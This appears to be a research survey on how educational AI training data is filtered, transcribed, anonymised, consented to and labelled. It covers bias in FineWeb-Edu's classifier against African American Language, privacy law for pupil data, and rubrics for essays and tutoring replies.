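FineWeb-Edu's classifier seems to respond to a page's style as well as to what it teaches. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* by having a language model reword 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add none and stay within 10 percent of the original length. The classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. About 6 percent of pages went from rejected to accepted, though the paper's abstract gives 7 percent. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps only about 9 percent of the text. With two similar filters distributed by Nvidia, average scores rose by more than 0.4 points.

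One of the pages, a personal review of tea with chocolate chips, originally scored 0.52. The reworded version, which has a heading and refers to the reviewer as "a user", scored 2.76, enough to round up to 3 and enter the dataset. By contrast, a classroom activity on binary code scored 4.17 before rewording and 4.15 after.

The rubric gives points for coherence and clear writing, so scores should depend somewhat on style, and a tidier page may be easier to use in class. But the third point also requires key concepts from school curricula, and the tea review contains none in either version. The rewording model may have added or dropped some facts despite its instructions, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz describe their numbers as approximate. Still, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined, so such errors are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

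Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz then asked whether the fault lay with the small classifier or with the large model whose ratings it had learned to copy. Three people scored each of 100 pages using the original rubric, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of a later version of Llama. This suggests that the large model is too generous, but the pages were chosen because their classifier scores changed most after rewording, and these are probably the pages where style misleads a model most. The judges were master's students on a language-processing course, and teachers might have scored the pages differently. The result is good evidence of a fault in difficult cases, but the 0.77-point gap is not an estimate for the web as a whole.

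People find the rubric hard to apply too. Ali and colleagues had 15 annotators, with backgrounds in computer science, English, physics or mathematics, re-score 511 of the rated pages. In a pilot without training, some annotators partly misunderstood the task despite having written instructions. After training, at least two of the three people who scored each page agreed on 78.5 percent of pages. Picking evenly at random from the six possible scores would have produced such a match 44 percent of the time. Ali and colleagues looked at the few pages with the widest disagreement and judged their educational value highly subjective.

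### Whose language the filters remove

Before FineWeb-Edu existed, researchers were asking whose writing filters remove. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gururangan and others (2022) on how developers' values enter the definition of a quality filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) describes two other studies. Dodge and others (2021) linked the filtering of C4, an older web collection, to a loss of terms for groups that face discrimination, and Lucy and others (2024) found cultural biases in language filters that can exclude some groups of people.

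Stranisci and Hardmeier's own experiment suggests that the direction of the skew depends on the filter. They counted mentions of well-known people in web pages before and after applying seven filters. A list of banned words removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men, partly because it targets pornography. A quality filter that used pages popular on Reddit as its reference set removed 33 percent of the mentions of Western women and 45 percent of those of Western men. They counted only people with a Wikipedia page, so the experiment doesn't measure how the filters affect writing *by* ordinary people.

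In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open pretraining collections for African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English used by many, but not all, African Americans. They used a classifier that estimates from a text's wording whether it is AAL. It flagged 15,907 of the 1.8 billion documents in FineWeb-Edu, or 0.0009 percent, and 10,470 of a sample of 38 million documents from FineWeb, or about 0.03 percent. The unrounded FineWeb share is about 31 times as large, with sampling error giving a range of roughly 25 to 40. Since FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, a flagged page was roughly one thirtieth as likely as the average page to pass the educational filter.

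The ratio of 31 is an unreliable measure of how much AAL was removed, because the classifier learned from tweets and makes many mistakes on web pages. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of AAL, all with some training in linguistics, check flagged pages from C4. They found features of AAL in 45 percent of the pages that the classifier had given a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23 percent of those above 0.9. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms or the names of artists such as Lil Wayne, which any sensible filter would reject. At least 12 percent of the flagged pages in the filtered version of C4 overlapped with hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues did not repeat this check on FineWeb, so the ratio reflects the removal of AAL, spam and lyrics in unknown proportions.

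Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of web pages flagged as AAL and as White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the AAL pages. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text, although such filters might be expected to remove the most AAL. This comparison is fairer than a simple count, but its AAL labels may also be unreliable, because it included only pages with a probability of at least 0.8, the range where the annotators of C4 had confirmed AAL least often. The AAL pages were also about a third shorter on average, which could affect some filters.

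The tweet figures in the table above help to separate the effect of dialect from that of genre. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the penalty on tweets associated with African Americans by 0.85 and on those associated with white Americans by 0.67. About four-fifths of the increase for the African American tweets therefore also appears for the white American tweets, and about a fifth is specific to the African American tweets. The model trained on FineWeb was already far worse at predicting the African American tweets, so the educational filter widened an existing gap. Separate tests are needed to find out how such a gap affects a pupil's marks or feedback.

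### Filters with other definitions of "educational"

Most later designs still use a model to score pages but change what it scores. Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), at Fab AI, an organisation that works on AI for education, argue in *Edu-QuRating* that a single score hides too much, because a page can be engaging but wrong, or accurate but badly ordered. They replaced it with six scores: overall level of difficulty, suitability for primary pupils, suitability for secondary pupils, factual accuracy, engagement and pedagogical structure. A large language model compared pairs of excerpts on each criterion, and a smaller model learned to assign scores that predict the winner, using the formula developers use for preference data. The test again measured agreement between two models, and the smaller model's scores picked the same winner as the large model in 92 percent of new pairs.

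The new scores correlate only weakly with the FineWeb-Edu score. Across 322 million pages that had already passed the FineWeb-Edu filter, the correlation was 0.04 for engagement and 0.33, the highest, for suitability for secondary pupils. Garrod and colleagues then kept the pages that scored above the median on accuracy, engagement and structure. Sixteen percent passed, compared with the 12.5 percent expected if the three qualities were unrelated and the 50 percent expected if they always went together, so a page that is strong on one is often weak on another.

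The effect on trained models was modest. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 38.1 to 39.0 percent, with most of the gain on ARC and HellaSwag and almost none on MMLU. A version that the team accidentally gave a stricter threshold for structure reached 39.6 percent. Results on the test closest to the filter's purpose, which was taken from teachers' exams, depended on the version used. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

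More criteria also mean more decisions that someone could dispute. Preschool materials split into two groups on factual accuracy, and Garrod and colleagues suspect this is because fairy tales are not factually accurate. Their additional rubrics for early reading mark down teaching guides that encourage "cueing", in which children use hints such as context to work out a word, on the grounds that research contradicts the method. A school that uses cueing would object, but it could see from the rubric what it was objecting to, which it could not do with a single score for educational value.

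Filters for other languages raise the question of whose schools define what counts as educational. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier reached an F1 of 0.48 on Portuguese pages. They trained their own classifier on GPT-4o's ratings of Portuguese pages, and it reached 0.77. They obtained those ratings with a translation of the FineWeb prompt, so their classifier still applies the same idea of what is educational.

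Ali and colleagues covered 35 European languages, using machine translations of their 511 human-scored English pages as the ground truth. A good result therefore shows that the filter scores a page in Basque much as people scored the English original, but not whether Basque teachers would value the same pages. Classifiers trained on ratings from three different language models put pages in nearly the same order, but some gave consistently higher scores than others, so a fixed threshold such as "3 or more" would select a different amount of text depending on the model. The team kept a fixed top share of pages instead. With the stricter of two settings, models trained on the selected pages scored about 7 percent higher on benchmarks than models trained on text filtered by simple rules, even though the dataset was 16 percent smaller.

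### Is standard written English a fair aim?

A defender of FineWeb-Edu could reply that schools teach standard written English, so teaching material should mostly be in it. This is a good argument. A clear page on photosynthesis is useful to pupils whatever they speak at home, and Deas and colleagues cite a recent study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote in White Mainstream English. Letting in more flagged web pages would not necessarily help, either. Annotators thought that 51 percent of the texts with features of AAL in the filtered version of C4 were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the style on social media. Annotators also judged that about a quarter of the AAL texts reinforced stereotypes, although they agreed little about which ones.

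Pretraining affects what a model can read as well as what it writes, and a tutor has to understand pupils who write the way they speak. In the baseline that Garrod and colleagues used, FineWeb-Edu supplied 70 percent of the text and the rest was mathematics and computer code, so nearly all the ordinary English the model saw had been selected as suitable for school. Standard English is a reasonable aim for a collection of teaching material, but it is a poor reason for making that collection almost all the English a model sees. When Garrod and colleagues replaced half of their filtered text with a general web collection, overall accuracy stayed the same and the results on everyday reasoning were the best of any mixture they tried.

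A more permissive filter would still not supply much natural African American Language (AAL), because transcripts of real conversations between AAL speakers are scarce on the web. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters and found that 11 were more likely to keep such transcripts than lyrics or tweets. They suspect that the scarcity of transcripts affects how much AAL a dataset contains more than the filters do. Collecting more natural AAL would require recording conversations with the speakers' permission.

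## How classrooms and pupils' work become data

Recordings of lessons and tutoring sessions contain language that is scarce on the web, such as a nine-year-old's half-finished explanation. Before a model can learn from a recording, someone has to transcribe it, cut it into pieces and remove the names, and some teams also tidy the wording. Each step loses some information, and the people doing the work decide what is lost, usually with one use of the data in mind.

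### From a lesson to a text file

Between 2010 and 2013 the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness (NCTE) filmed American maths lessons in 4th and 5th grade, where most pupils are nine to eleven. Demszky and Hill (2022) released transcripts of 1,660 of these lessons in *The NCTE Transcripts*. Each classroom had three cameras, a microphone on the teacher's lapel and another for the pupils, and transcribers at a commercial company typed what they could hear. They could note laughter or crosstalk in square brackets, but the transcripts contain little or nothing about a pupil who pointed at a diagram or sat silent.

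The microphones picked up teachers more clearly than pupils. Transcribers marked at least part of an utterance as inaudible in 4 percent of teachers' utterances and 21 percent of pupils'. Teachers spoke 88 percent of the transcribed words, and lesson averages suggest that their turns were about 29 words long and pupils' about four. Teachers do talk more, but the inaudible passages reduce the pupils' share further by an unknown amount. About a fifth of the pupils had limited English proficiency, and if one of them whispered an explanation to a neighbour in Spanish, the transcript probably omits it.

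Researchers then cut the lessons into units small enough to judge. Raters had scored the quality of the maths teaching in stretches of seven and a half minutes, so *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Language Models to Measure Instruction Quality* (2024) divides the lessons into 9,886 segments. For finer labels, experts read single exchanges, each a pupil's remark and the teacher's reply. In one, the pupil says "Four fifths – no, 80 percent" and the teacher asks "How come you can't put it there?" The experts labelled this a "focusing question", one that draws out the pupil's own thinking, but the two lines alone don't show what "it" or "there" refers to. When experts labelled pupils' reasoning, Demszky and Hill left out utterances of fewer than eight words because they thought these were unlikely to contain any. That probably excluded most of what pupils said, including answers like "because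 it's even".

Transcripts of online tutoring have different gaps. In *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)*, Kizilcec, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) released transcripts of 4,654 maths sessions from UPchieve, an American nonprofit that tutors low-income middle and high school pupils for free. The sessions last more than 50 minutes on average, but the average transcript has only 389 tokens, which a person could read aloud in about three minutes. The rest of the time presumably went on thinking, typing and working on the shared whiteboard. Kizilcec and colleagues plan to add audio, video and whiteboard activity later.

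For *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) edited their transcripts much more heavily. They fine-tuned an AI tutor on transcribed recordings from Polygence, a company that pairs pupils with PhD-level tutors for projects lasting several months. A language model corrected the grammar, deleted interjections such as "yeah" and "uh-huh", and merged consecutive remarks so that the two speakers alternated. It also removed or reworded tutors' personal anecdotes and any mention of having a body.

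Cutting the anecdotes makes sense because an AI tutor trained on them might claim to remember medical school. But it can also remove evidence of how a relationship develops over months, which is partly why Perczel and colleagues value these data. Rapport and personal guidance took up as much as a quarter of first sessions. If a pupil speaks African American Language, correcting the grammar may replace its features with standard ones, so a dataset could lose the dialect even though its speakers were recorded.

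Eynon (2022), in *Datafication and the role of schooling*, warns that whatever is easy to measure in school life tends to become the goal. Pupils' share of the talk is easy to measure, and Perczel and colleagues use it as one of six signs of good tutoring. They cite a trial on Polygence that linked more pupil talk to confidence and satisfaction. In the NCTE lessons, however, pupils' share of the words or turns had no clear correlation with how much a teacher contributed to test results. Pupils' reasoning and teachers' use of pupils' ideas did correlate with it, but identifying them requires a judgement about meaning, which is harder to make from a fragment.

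### Removing names

Kizilcec and colleagues fine-tuned two small models to find names, ages, schools, addresses and other identifying details. Together, the models found 97.7 percent of these details in 100 test transcripts. Software then replaced each detail with a plausible substitute instead of a blank. This method, called "hiding in plain sight", protects people when the models miss a detail, because a reader cannot tell a real name from the invented ones around it.

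Zent, Smith and Woodhead (2025), in *PIIvot*, used the same method for the Question-Anchored Tutoring Dialogues, a set of maths chats from the British learning platform Eedi. People also checked all 68,717 messages by hand. The team advises against publishing the detection model with the data, since anyone could use it to look for any real names that remained.

Substitution suits maths, where a problem about Maya's apples doesn't change if the apples belong to Zoe. In a history or geography lesson, however, the place may be what the lesson is about. Zent and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the replaced words do not matter.

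### Who is in the collections

*Edustories* (Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,492 accounts by Czech trainee teachers instead of recordings. The trainees describe a pupil's difficult behaviour, the pupil's background, what they did and how it turned out. The table compares this collection with the four others. The pupils' shares of the talk are approximate, and those for the two sets of online maths sessions are calculated from published word and token counts.

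| Collection | Source and size | Pupils | Pupils' share of the talk | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCTE transcripts | 1,660 maths lessons by 317 teachers in four US districts | Grades 4 and 5; 43% African American, 23% Hispanic, 67% on free or reduced-price lunch | 12% | More than a decade old; no link between a speaker and a pupil's background |
| Question-Anchored Tutoring Dialogues | 1,971 maths chats with human tutors on Eedi | 1,073 pupils, mostly of middle-school age; none known to be in the US | 22% | No personal details attached to a chat; no link between one pupil's sessions |
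| Million Tutoring Moves, first release | 4,654 maths sessions from UPchieve | Low-income US pupils in middle and high school | 33% | No audio, video or whiteboard |
| TeachLM | Over 100,000 hours of project tutoring on Polygence, in more than 150 subjects | Pupils who joined to pursue a project of their own | 30% | Private, so outsiders cannot inspect it |
| Edustories | 1,492 accounts by 241 trainee teachers | Czech elementary and high school pupils, most often aged 12 | None | Only the teacher's side |

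Most of the public data comes from maths teaching in English. Kizilcec and colleagues chose maths for their first release because it gave them a coherent subject, and Zent and colleagues note that developers of language models want data on mathematical reasoning. Researchers on maths teaching also already had detailed schemes for coding classroom talk. The youngest children are largely absent, perhaps because online tutoring requires pupils who can type. None of these datasets would be much use for training a model to tutor early reading, or history in Welsh.

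The tutoring collections also favour sessions that went well. Zent and colleagues kept only chats with at least 20 messages, including seven from each side. From the 4,129 that met their criteria, they picked those with the most varied tutoring moves, then removed 28 in which nobody seemed to learn anything. Perczel and colleagues kept only projects in which pupil and tutor stayed together throughout. These choices are sensible for teaching a model what good tutoring looks like, but they leave few examples of what a tutor might do when a pupil types two words and leaves. Some pupils will do this with an AI tutor too.

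Edustories preserves some of what transcripts lose, because a trainee can explain what happened last week and why it mattered. But every fact about the child comes from an adult who was having trouble with that child. The most common entry in the dataset's column for disorders is "lying". The most common outcome is "long-term success", although a trainee on placement may not stay long enough to observe it.

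### Privacy against checks for bias

A developer who trains a model on the Eedi chats cannot use the released data to check whether tutors give girls fewer hints than boys, or whether the model misreads pupils who are new to English. Zent and colleagues chart the self-reported location, gender and age of their pupils as a group, but the individual chats are not labelled with these details. *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) reports the same problem with a set of Khan Academy dialogues.

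In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate pupils using the Eedi chats. They sensibly recommend evaluating such methods across demographic groups before using them in real education, but nobody can do this with the Eedi dataset.

Eedi did not attach the details because they could have identified pupils. If it had released gender in two categories, age in five and ethnicity in six, there would have been 60 combinations, with an average of 18 pupils in each. Adding ten countries would have made 600 combinations and brought the average below two. Many pupils would then have been the only one with their combination, and a classmate could have picked out their chats. A common safeguard, k-anonymity, requires at least k people to share every combination, so the data's owner has to merge or delete the rare ones. Those are often the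 minority groups that most need the check.

Several remedies exist, and each gives something up.

Controlled access keeps the details in a dataset but restricts who sees them. The Measures of Effective Teaching collection, 2,500 American classroom recordings with pupils' and teachers' demographic data, works this way. Demszky and Hill report that researchers must pay a subscription and use a remote server that does not support many kinds of machine learning, which gives developers a reason to choose data that is easier to use. A lighter form of control relies on users' agreement to certain terms, which is easy to set up but hard to enforce. For example, anyone who downloads *MathMentorDB (labeled subset)*, a set of conversations from an online maths community, must agree not to identify the people in it.

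As a compromise, the NCTE data describe whole classrooms. Researchers can compare classes with different proportions of poor pupils or English learners, but they cannot see differences within a class. A teacher might follow up on eight of every ten remarks by white pupils and two of every ten by black pupils. If the two groups speak equally often, the class average is five in ten, the same as for a teacher who follows up on half of each group's remarks.

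The owner could also run the tests itself and publish the results. Eedi evidently holds gender, age and location for at least some pupils, so this would put little new information at risk. Outsiders would have to trust the company, whose paid employees made and annotated the dataset, unless it let an independent auditor repeat the work. Testing by ethnicity or home language might require asking pupils for information the company does not have.

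Guessing pupils' gender and ethnic background from their names would be easier but less reliable. GPT-4o was instructed to preserve both when it replaced the names in the Eedi chats with invented ones. An analyst could therefore sort the chats by invented name, but would mostly learn which groups GPT-4o associates with which names. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) assigns demographic details to simulated pupils instead of using real children. This can show how a tutor responds to a stated identity, but not whether a dataset represents the real group.

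For existing collections, an internal test with an outside auditor seems to be the best compromise. For new ones, the makers could ask families for background details when they ask for consent, and store the answers separately from the transcripts. Even then, a rate of 50 percent in a group of 30 pupils would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so only large differences would be detectable in small collections.

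### Who said yes

Demszky and Hill had consent from parents and teachers to share the anonymised lessons, and people who use the transcripts must agree not to surveil or punish teachers with them. The other collections had weaker permission from pupils. Because each tutor appears in many chats, Zent and colleagues sought explicit consent from tutors, and 25 of 31 gave it. They could not get any consent from pupils beyond the platform's terms and conditions, so they cut the links between each pupil's sessions, which meant that changes in a pupil over time could no longer be tracked. They also state that legal permission alone is not sufficient.

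Polygence relied on its terms of use, a notice at the start of each recorded call and the chance to opt out. For Edustories, the trainee teachers gave written consent to the use of their accounts. Those accounts include children's ages, hobbies and diagnoses, and Štefánik and colleagues describe protecting the children through anonymisation and an ethics review.

People do refuse to share data when they get a clear chance. *Supervised Fine-Tuning LLMs to Behave as Pedagogical Agents in Programming Education* (2025) draws on an Australian university's course forum, where the lecturers of fifteen courses could opt out and ten did. Students had written the questions, but the lecturers decided whether they could be used. The remaining courses still supplied about 129,000 question-and-answer pairs.

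Once a dataset is public, the first decision about consent covers every later use. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) analysed a public dataset of 203 undergraduates' chats with an AI tutor and relied on the dataset's creators for ethical approval, consent and anonymisation. This is normal practice and avoids asking students for consent repeatedly, but the students could not have known in advance every purpose their chats would be used for.

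### What the law allows

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers schools that take federal education money. It generally requires a parent's written consent before a school discloses identifiable information from a pupil's records, and the right to consent passes to the pupil at 18 or on entering college. The main exception for vendors lets a school treat a company as a "school official" if the company does work that staff would otherwise do and the school keeps direct control over how the company uses the records. Marking essays for the school can fit this exception, but training a general commercial model on identifiable essays probably does not. FERPA does not restrict records once a school has removed identifying details and reasonably concluded that nobody could work out whose they are.

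The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires commercial online services to get verifiable consent from a parent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It does not cover older pupils. The Federal Trade Commission amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need separate consent to pass a child's information to third parties unless the service depends on it, and the commission stated that training AI does not qualify for this exception. Companies also may not keep the information indefinitely. The commission left out a proposed clause on schools consenting in place of parents, so its older guidance still matters. That guidance allows a school to consent if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes.

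The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and consent is only one of several. When an online service relies on a child's consent, a parent must authorise it if the child is under 16, though countries may lower that age to as little as 13. Diagnoses such as those in Edustories count as health data, and using them requires a stronger justification if the child is identifiable. The regulation covers data in which a code replaces the person's name, but not anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case.

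Britain kept most of the GDPR and set 13 as the age at which children can consent to online services processing their data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires services that children are likely to use to take account of children's need for greater protection. Guidance from England's Department for Education is unusually direct about training, and it relies on copyright as well as privacy. Pupils own the original work they produce, and a school must not let anyone train a generative model on it without permission or a copyright exception. If the pupil is too young to give permission, it must come from a parent.

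Both American and European law make anonymous data much easier to share, which encourages dataset makers to remove the details needed to check for bias. Kizilcec and colleagues used FERPA, COPPA and a medical privacy rule to decide which identifiers to remove. Removing them reduces the risk to pupils, but it does not show that any pupils agreed to the use of their data.

### Contracts and a lawsuit

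Some American schools are now using contracts to secure data protections that the law leaves unclear. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* describes terms that the American Federation of Teachers wrote and Microsoft accepted in September 2026, which a district can add to its existing contract. They ban the use of pupils' or teachers' data to train AI models, require notice of a data breach within 72 hours, and let the district end the contract and seek damages if the company breaks the terms. By December about two dozen districts had expressed interest. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns against AI in classrooms, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" because they do not address AI's effects on learning and well-being.

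In November, Anthropic signed up to an agreement that AFT (2026) described as legally binding and enforceable in thousands of schools. *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the safeguards cover Claude for Teachers, so they would presumably apply to pupils' work mainly when a teacher uploads it.

These terms go further than FERPA in one respect, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that individuals cannot sue to enforce that law's disclosure rules. But the contract gives its remedies to the district, not the family, and a district that never adopts the terms does not benefit from them. A contract between a district and Microsoft also would not stop a separate tutoring platform from releasing its chats for research.

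Law360's *Microsoft Harvests K-12 Student Data, Class Action Claims* reports that four public school pupils in Spokane, Washington, have brought a proposed class action against Microsoft. They allege that the company used its partnerships with schools to collect and profit from large amounts of personal data, in breach of state and federal law. The case concerns school data in general more than the training of models, but it raises a question that also applies to training data, which is whether a school's agreement with a company can take the place of a family's.

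## How rubrics define good writing and good teaching

Annotators need a rubric or codebook that defines what to look for in an essay or a tutoring session. Teachers disagree about what makes an essay good or a tutor's reply helpful, so the people who write the rubric or codebook choose among these views.

### From an idea to a label

Skill in argument, like proficiency in English, is a construct, a quality that researchers can measure only indirectly. They first define the skill, perhaps as the ability to take a position and support it with reasons. Then they choose signs that an annotator can find in the text, such as a sentence stating the position, and decide how those signs determine a label, such as a score of 4 out of 6.

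*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) sets out this chain in a prompt for a language model that marks essays from 0 to 4. The model must base its score only on features that the rubric names, and must give 0 to any response in a language other than English. A well-argued essay in Spanish would therefore score 0. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure writing in English, but wrong if someone later reports it as a measure of reasoning.

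A rubric loses construct validity if it leaves out part of the quality it is meant to measure, such as the use of evidence in an argument, or if its scores partly depend on something else, such as handwriting. Annotators can agree closely despite either fault, since they may all be following the same flawed instructions.

### Good writing in PERSUADE 2.0

Several studies of fairness in automated marking use PERSUADE 2.0, which *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation* introduced. It contains over 25,000 argumentative essays on 15 topics by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. According to the Learning Agency's *Improving Student Writing Through AI*, its makers selected them from about 600,000 essays supplied by eight organisations and states. Crossley, Baffour and colleagues (2022) describe the first version of the corpus in *The persuasive essays for rating, selecting, and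 understanding argumentative and discourse elements*. They kept only essays of at least 150 words in which at least 75 percent of the words were correctly spelled American English.

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) report that trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 6, using a rubric from the SAT, the American college admissions test. On the SAT's old six-point scale, a top essay develops a point of view with insight and supports it with apt examples and reasons. It also moves smoothly between ideas, has varied vocabulary and sentences, and is free of most errors in grammar, usage and mechanics.

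The rater has to compress all of this into one number. One essay can get a 4 for a strong argument in clumsy sentences and another for a thin argument in polished ones, and the score alone doesn't show the difference. The College Board, which runs the SAT, later adopted separate scores for reading, analysis and writing. ACARA's *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program* lists the ten criteria that markers of Australia's national test use. These include audience, ideas, cohesion, punctuation and spelling, so a teacher can see which ones need attention.

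PERSUADE's raters also labelled the parts of each essay as a lead, position, claim, counterclaim, rebuttal, evidence or concluding statement. These categories come from later simplifications of a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. Toulmin's model included a warrant, which explains why the evidence supports the claim, and qualifiers, which signal how strong the argument is. PERSUADE has no separate category for either. If a pupil writes "this survey covered only one school, so it may not apply to ours", an annotator has to give that good reasoning some other label.

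The definitions best suit an essay that announces its opinion early. A lead should point towards the thesis, and a concluding statement restates the position and claims. According to *Supplementary Material* (2026), which summarises the criteria for rating each part, a position is ineffective if it takes no clear stance. Some writing traditions differ, such as the Japanese pattern *ki-shō-ten-ketsu*, in which the writer introduces a topic, develops it, turns to something that seems unrelated and only then ties everything together. Judging by the definitions, an annotator could still label an opinion at the end as a position, but the opening might look like a weak lead, and the ending could not restate a position that had not yet appeared. Pupils with Japanese parents do not necessarily write this way in an American exam.

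The SAT scale has no rule about dialect. In African American Language, "he be working" means that he works regularly, and a rater has to decide whether to count it as a grammatical error. In *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, Johnson and VanBrackle (2012) studied raters on a different exam, required by an American state. The raters had been trained to judge each essay as a whole, but they still discriminated against "errors" typical of African American English while treating those typical of second-language writers leniently. Raters can therefore apply a criterion that mentions only "errors" differently to different writers. The raters who labelled the parts of PERSUADE's essays had anti-bias training, but Crossley and colleagues report no test of its effect.

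Raters never see the work of some second-language writers because the corpus excludes short essays, such as a beginner's 120 words of clear English. The second-language essays it does include are unevenly spread across topics. In the portion of PERSUADE that Yang and colleagues analysed, non-native speakers wrote 561 of 5,592 essays, and 374 of those 561 were about distance learning. Any check of how the rubric works for these pupils would therefore rely largely on one of the six topics.

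Essays in different styles can earn high scores. Morris, Crossley and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing effective writing styles in the PERSUADE corpus*, grouped 4,170 highly rated essays by their linguistic features and found four styles, which they call structured, conversational, reportive and academic. Because the study covers only highly rated essays, it cannot show which styles raters marked down.

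Crossley and colleagues worry that software trained on PERSUADE's argumentative essays could spread the idea that academic writing mainly means argument. Secondary schools already set such essays more often than most university courses do. By the time the researchers raised this concern, more than 2,000 teams had entered a competition with $160,000 in prizes to build models that recognise the parts of these essays.

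### Good teaching as moves or dimensions

The National Tutoring Observatory at Cornell University has built a codebook that names what tutors do, from giving a hint to praising a pupil's method. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tutor Move Taxonomy* that they drafted it from research on learning. Two veteran mathematics educators, both with doctorates in the learning sciences, then revised it against real transcripts.

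*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of this revision, from January to July 2026. Each week the two educators separately labelled new messages from American and British tutoring sessions, discussed their differences until they agreed, and rewrote unclear codebook entries. Each estimated that the project took about 300 hours. The codebook has 29 moves, each with a definition, clear examples, similar cases that do not qualify and borderline cases that do. The educators did not relabel earlier messages when they refined a definition, so the finished labels were made under slightly different rules over several months.

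He and colleagues also tried a faster method. Six language models labelled 6,595 new messages using the January codebook, and the researchers selected cases where the models disagreed. Each educator spent just under three hours labelling 60 of these and explaining the choices. Another model then rewrote the codebook from the explanations. With this version, models matched the educators' labels on 64.9 percent of test messages, compared with 57.8 percent for the codebook that had taken six months and 53.4 percent for the January one. When the educators instead edited revisions that a model had proposed, accuracy barely changed.

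The models became better at reproducing the judgement of two people, but this doesn't show that the 29 moves are the right ones. The educators had also just spent six months with the material, so three hours might not be enough for newcomers.

Zhou and colleagues say that they do not presume what good tutoring is and will compare the moves with pupils' results. But their codebook is not entirely neutral, because it ranks the moves that support learning by how much they engage the pupil, from giving the answer at the bottom to prompting the pupil to connect related concepts at the top.

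*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) introduces MRBench, a benchmark of 192 maths conversations that each end with a pupil's mistake or confusion. Annotators judge the tutor's next reply on eight dimensions, each with an openly stated preferred answer. The reply should identify the mistake, locate it, offer correct guidance and make the next step clear, without revealing the final answer. It should also follow logically from what the pupil said, sound encouraging and sound human.

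Suppose a pupil works out 3 × (4 + 2) and gets 14. The tutor replies, "Nearly! You multiplied 3 by 4 before adding the 2. The brackets come first, so 4 + 2 is 6, and 3 × 6 is 18. Now try 5 × (1 + 3)." The table shows how annotators might judge each part.

| Part of the reply | Label among the 29 moves | Judgement on MRBench |
|---|---|---|
| "Nearly! You multiplied 3 by 4 before adding the 2." | Feedback: incorrect | Identifies and locates the mistake; encouraging tone |
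| "The brackets come first, so 4 + 2 is 6, and 3 × 6 is 18." | Explaining a procedure | Gives correct guidance, but reveals the answer |
| "Now try 5 × (1 + 3)." | Prompting an action, or perhaps giving an example | Makes the next step clear |

The whole reply is also coherent and sounds human, so it would probably get the desired rating on seven of MRBench's eight dimensions, missing only the one about revealing the answer. However, it would not count as "giving answer" among the 29 moves, because Zhou and colleagues reserve that label for a solution without its steps. The models He and colleagues used had to assign one label per message. They would most likely assign "explaining procedural", which is near the bottom of the engagement scale and would not record the encouragement or the new problem.

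If the tutor had asked only "Which part did you work out first, and why?", the result would be reversed. An MRBench annotator might say that this question neither identifies nor locates the mistake. Under the Cornell codebook, it counts as a prompt for self-explanation, which is near the top of the engagement scale. A developer's choice between the two replies could therefore depend on which scheme they used.

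Maurya and colleagues used four annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer science. They did not require teaching experience, reasoning that annotators could judge replies as a potential user or pupil would. To check the scheme, the four annotators labelled eight conversations, and none wanted to add or remove a dimension. This suggests that the annotators found the scheme workable, but experienced teachers might have chosen other dimensions.

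Later researchers have built on it all the same. *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025) uses an enlarged MRBench of 491 conversations with human labels for four of the dimensions. Within eighteen months, one team's criteria had become close to a definition of an effective reply. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) starts from the premise that such a reply must identify and locate the mistake, guide without revealing the answer and offer a next step.

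### Where ideas of good teaching differ

Maurya and colleagues discourage revealing the answer immediately because they want pupils to take an active part. In *GeoDial*, Pal Chowdhury, Rooein and colleagues (2026) have a similar aim for their geometry tutoring conversations, but they also record where teachers point on a diagram. Teachers highlighted something on the diagram in about 45 percent of their turns, and a text-only codebook would miss these highlights. The figure may be higher than in ordinary tutoring because the researchers paid a bonus of 10 pence for each highlighted diagram.

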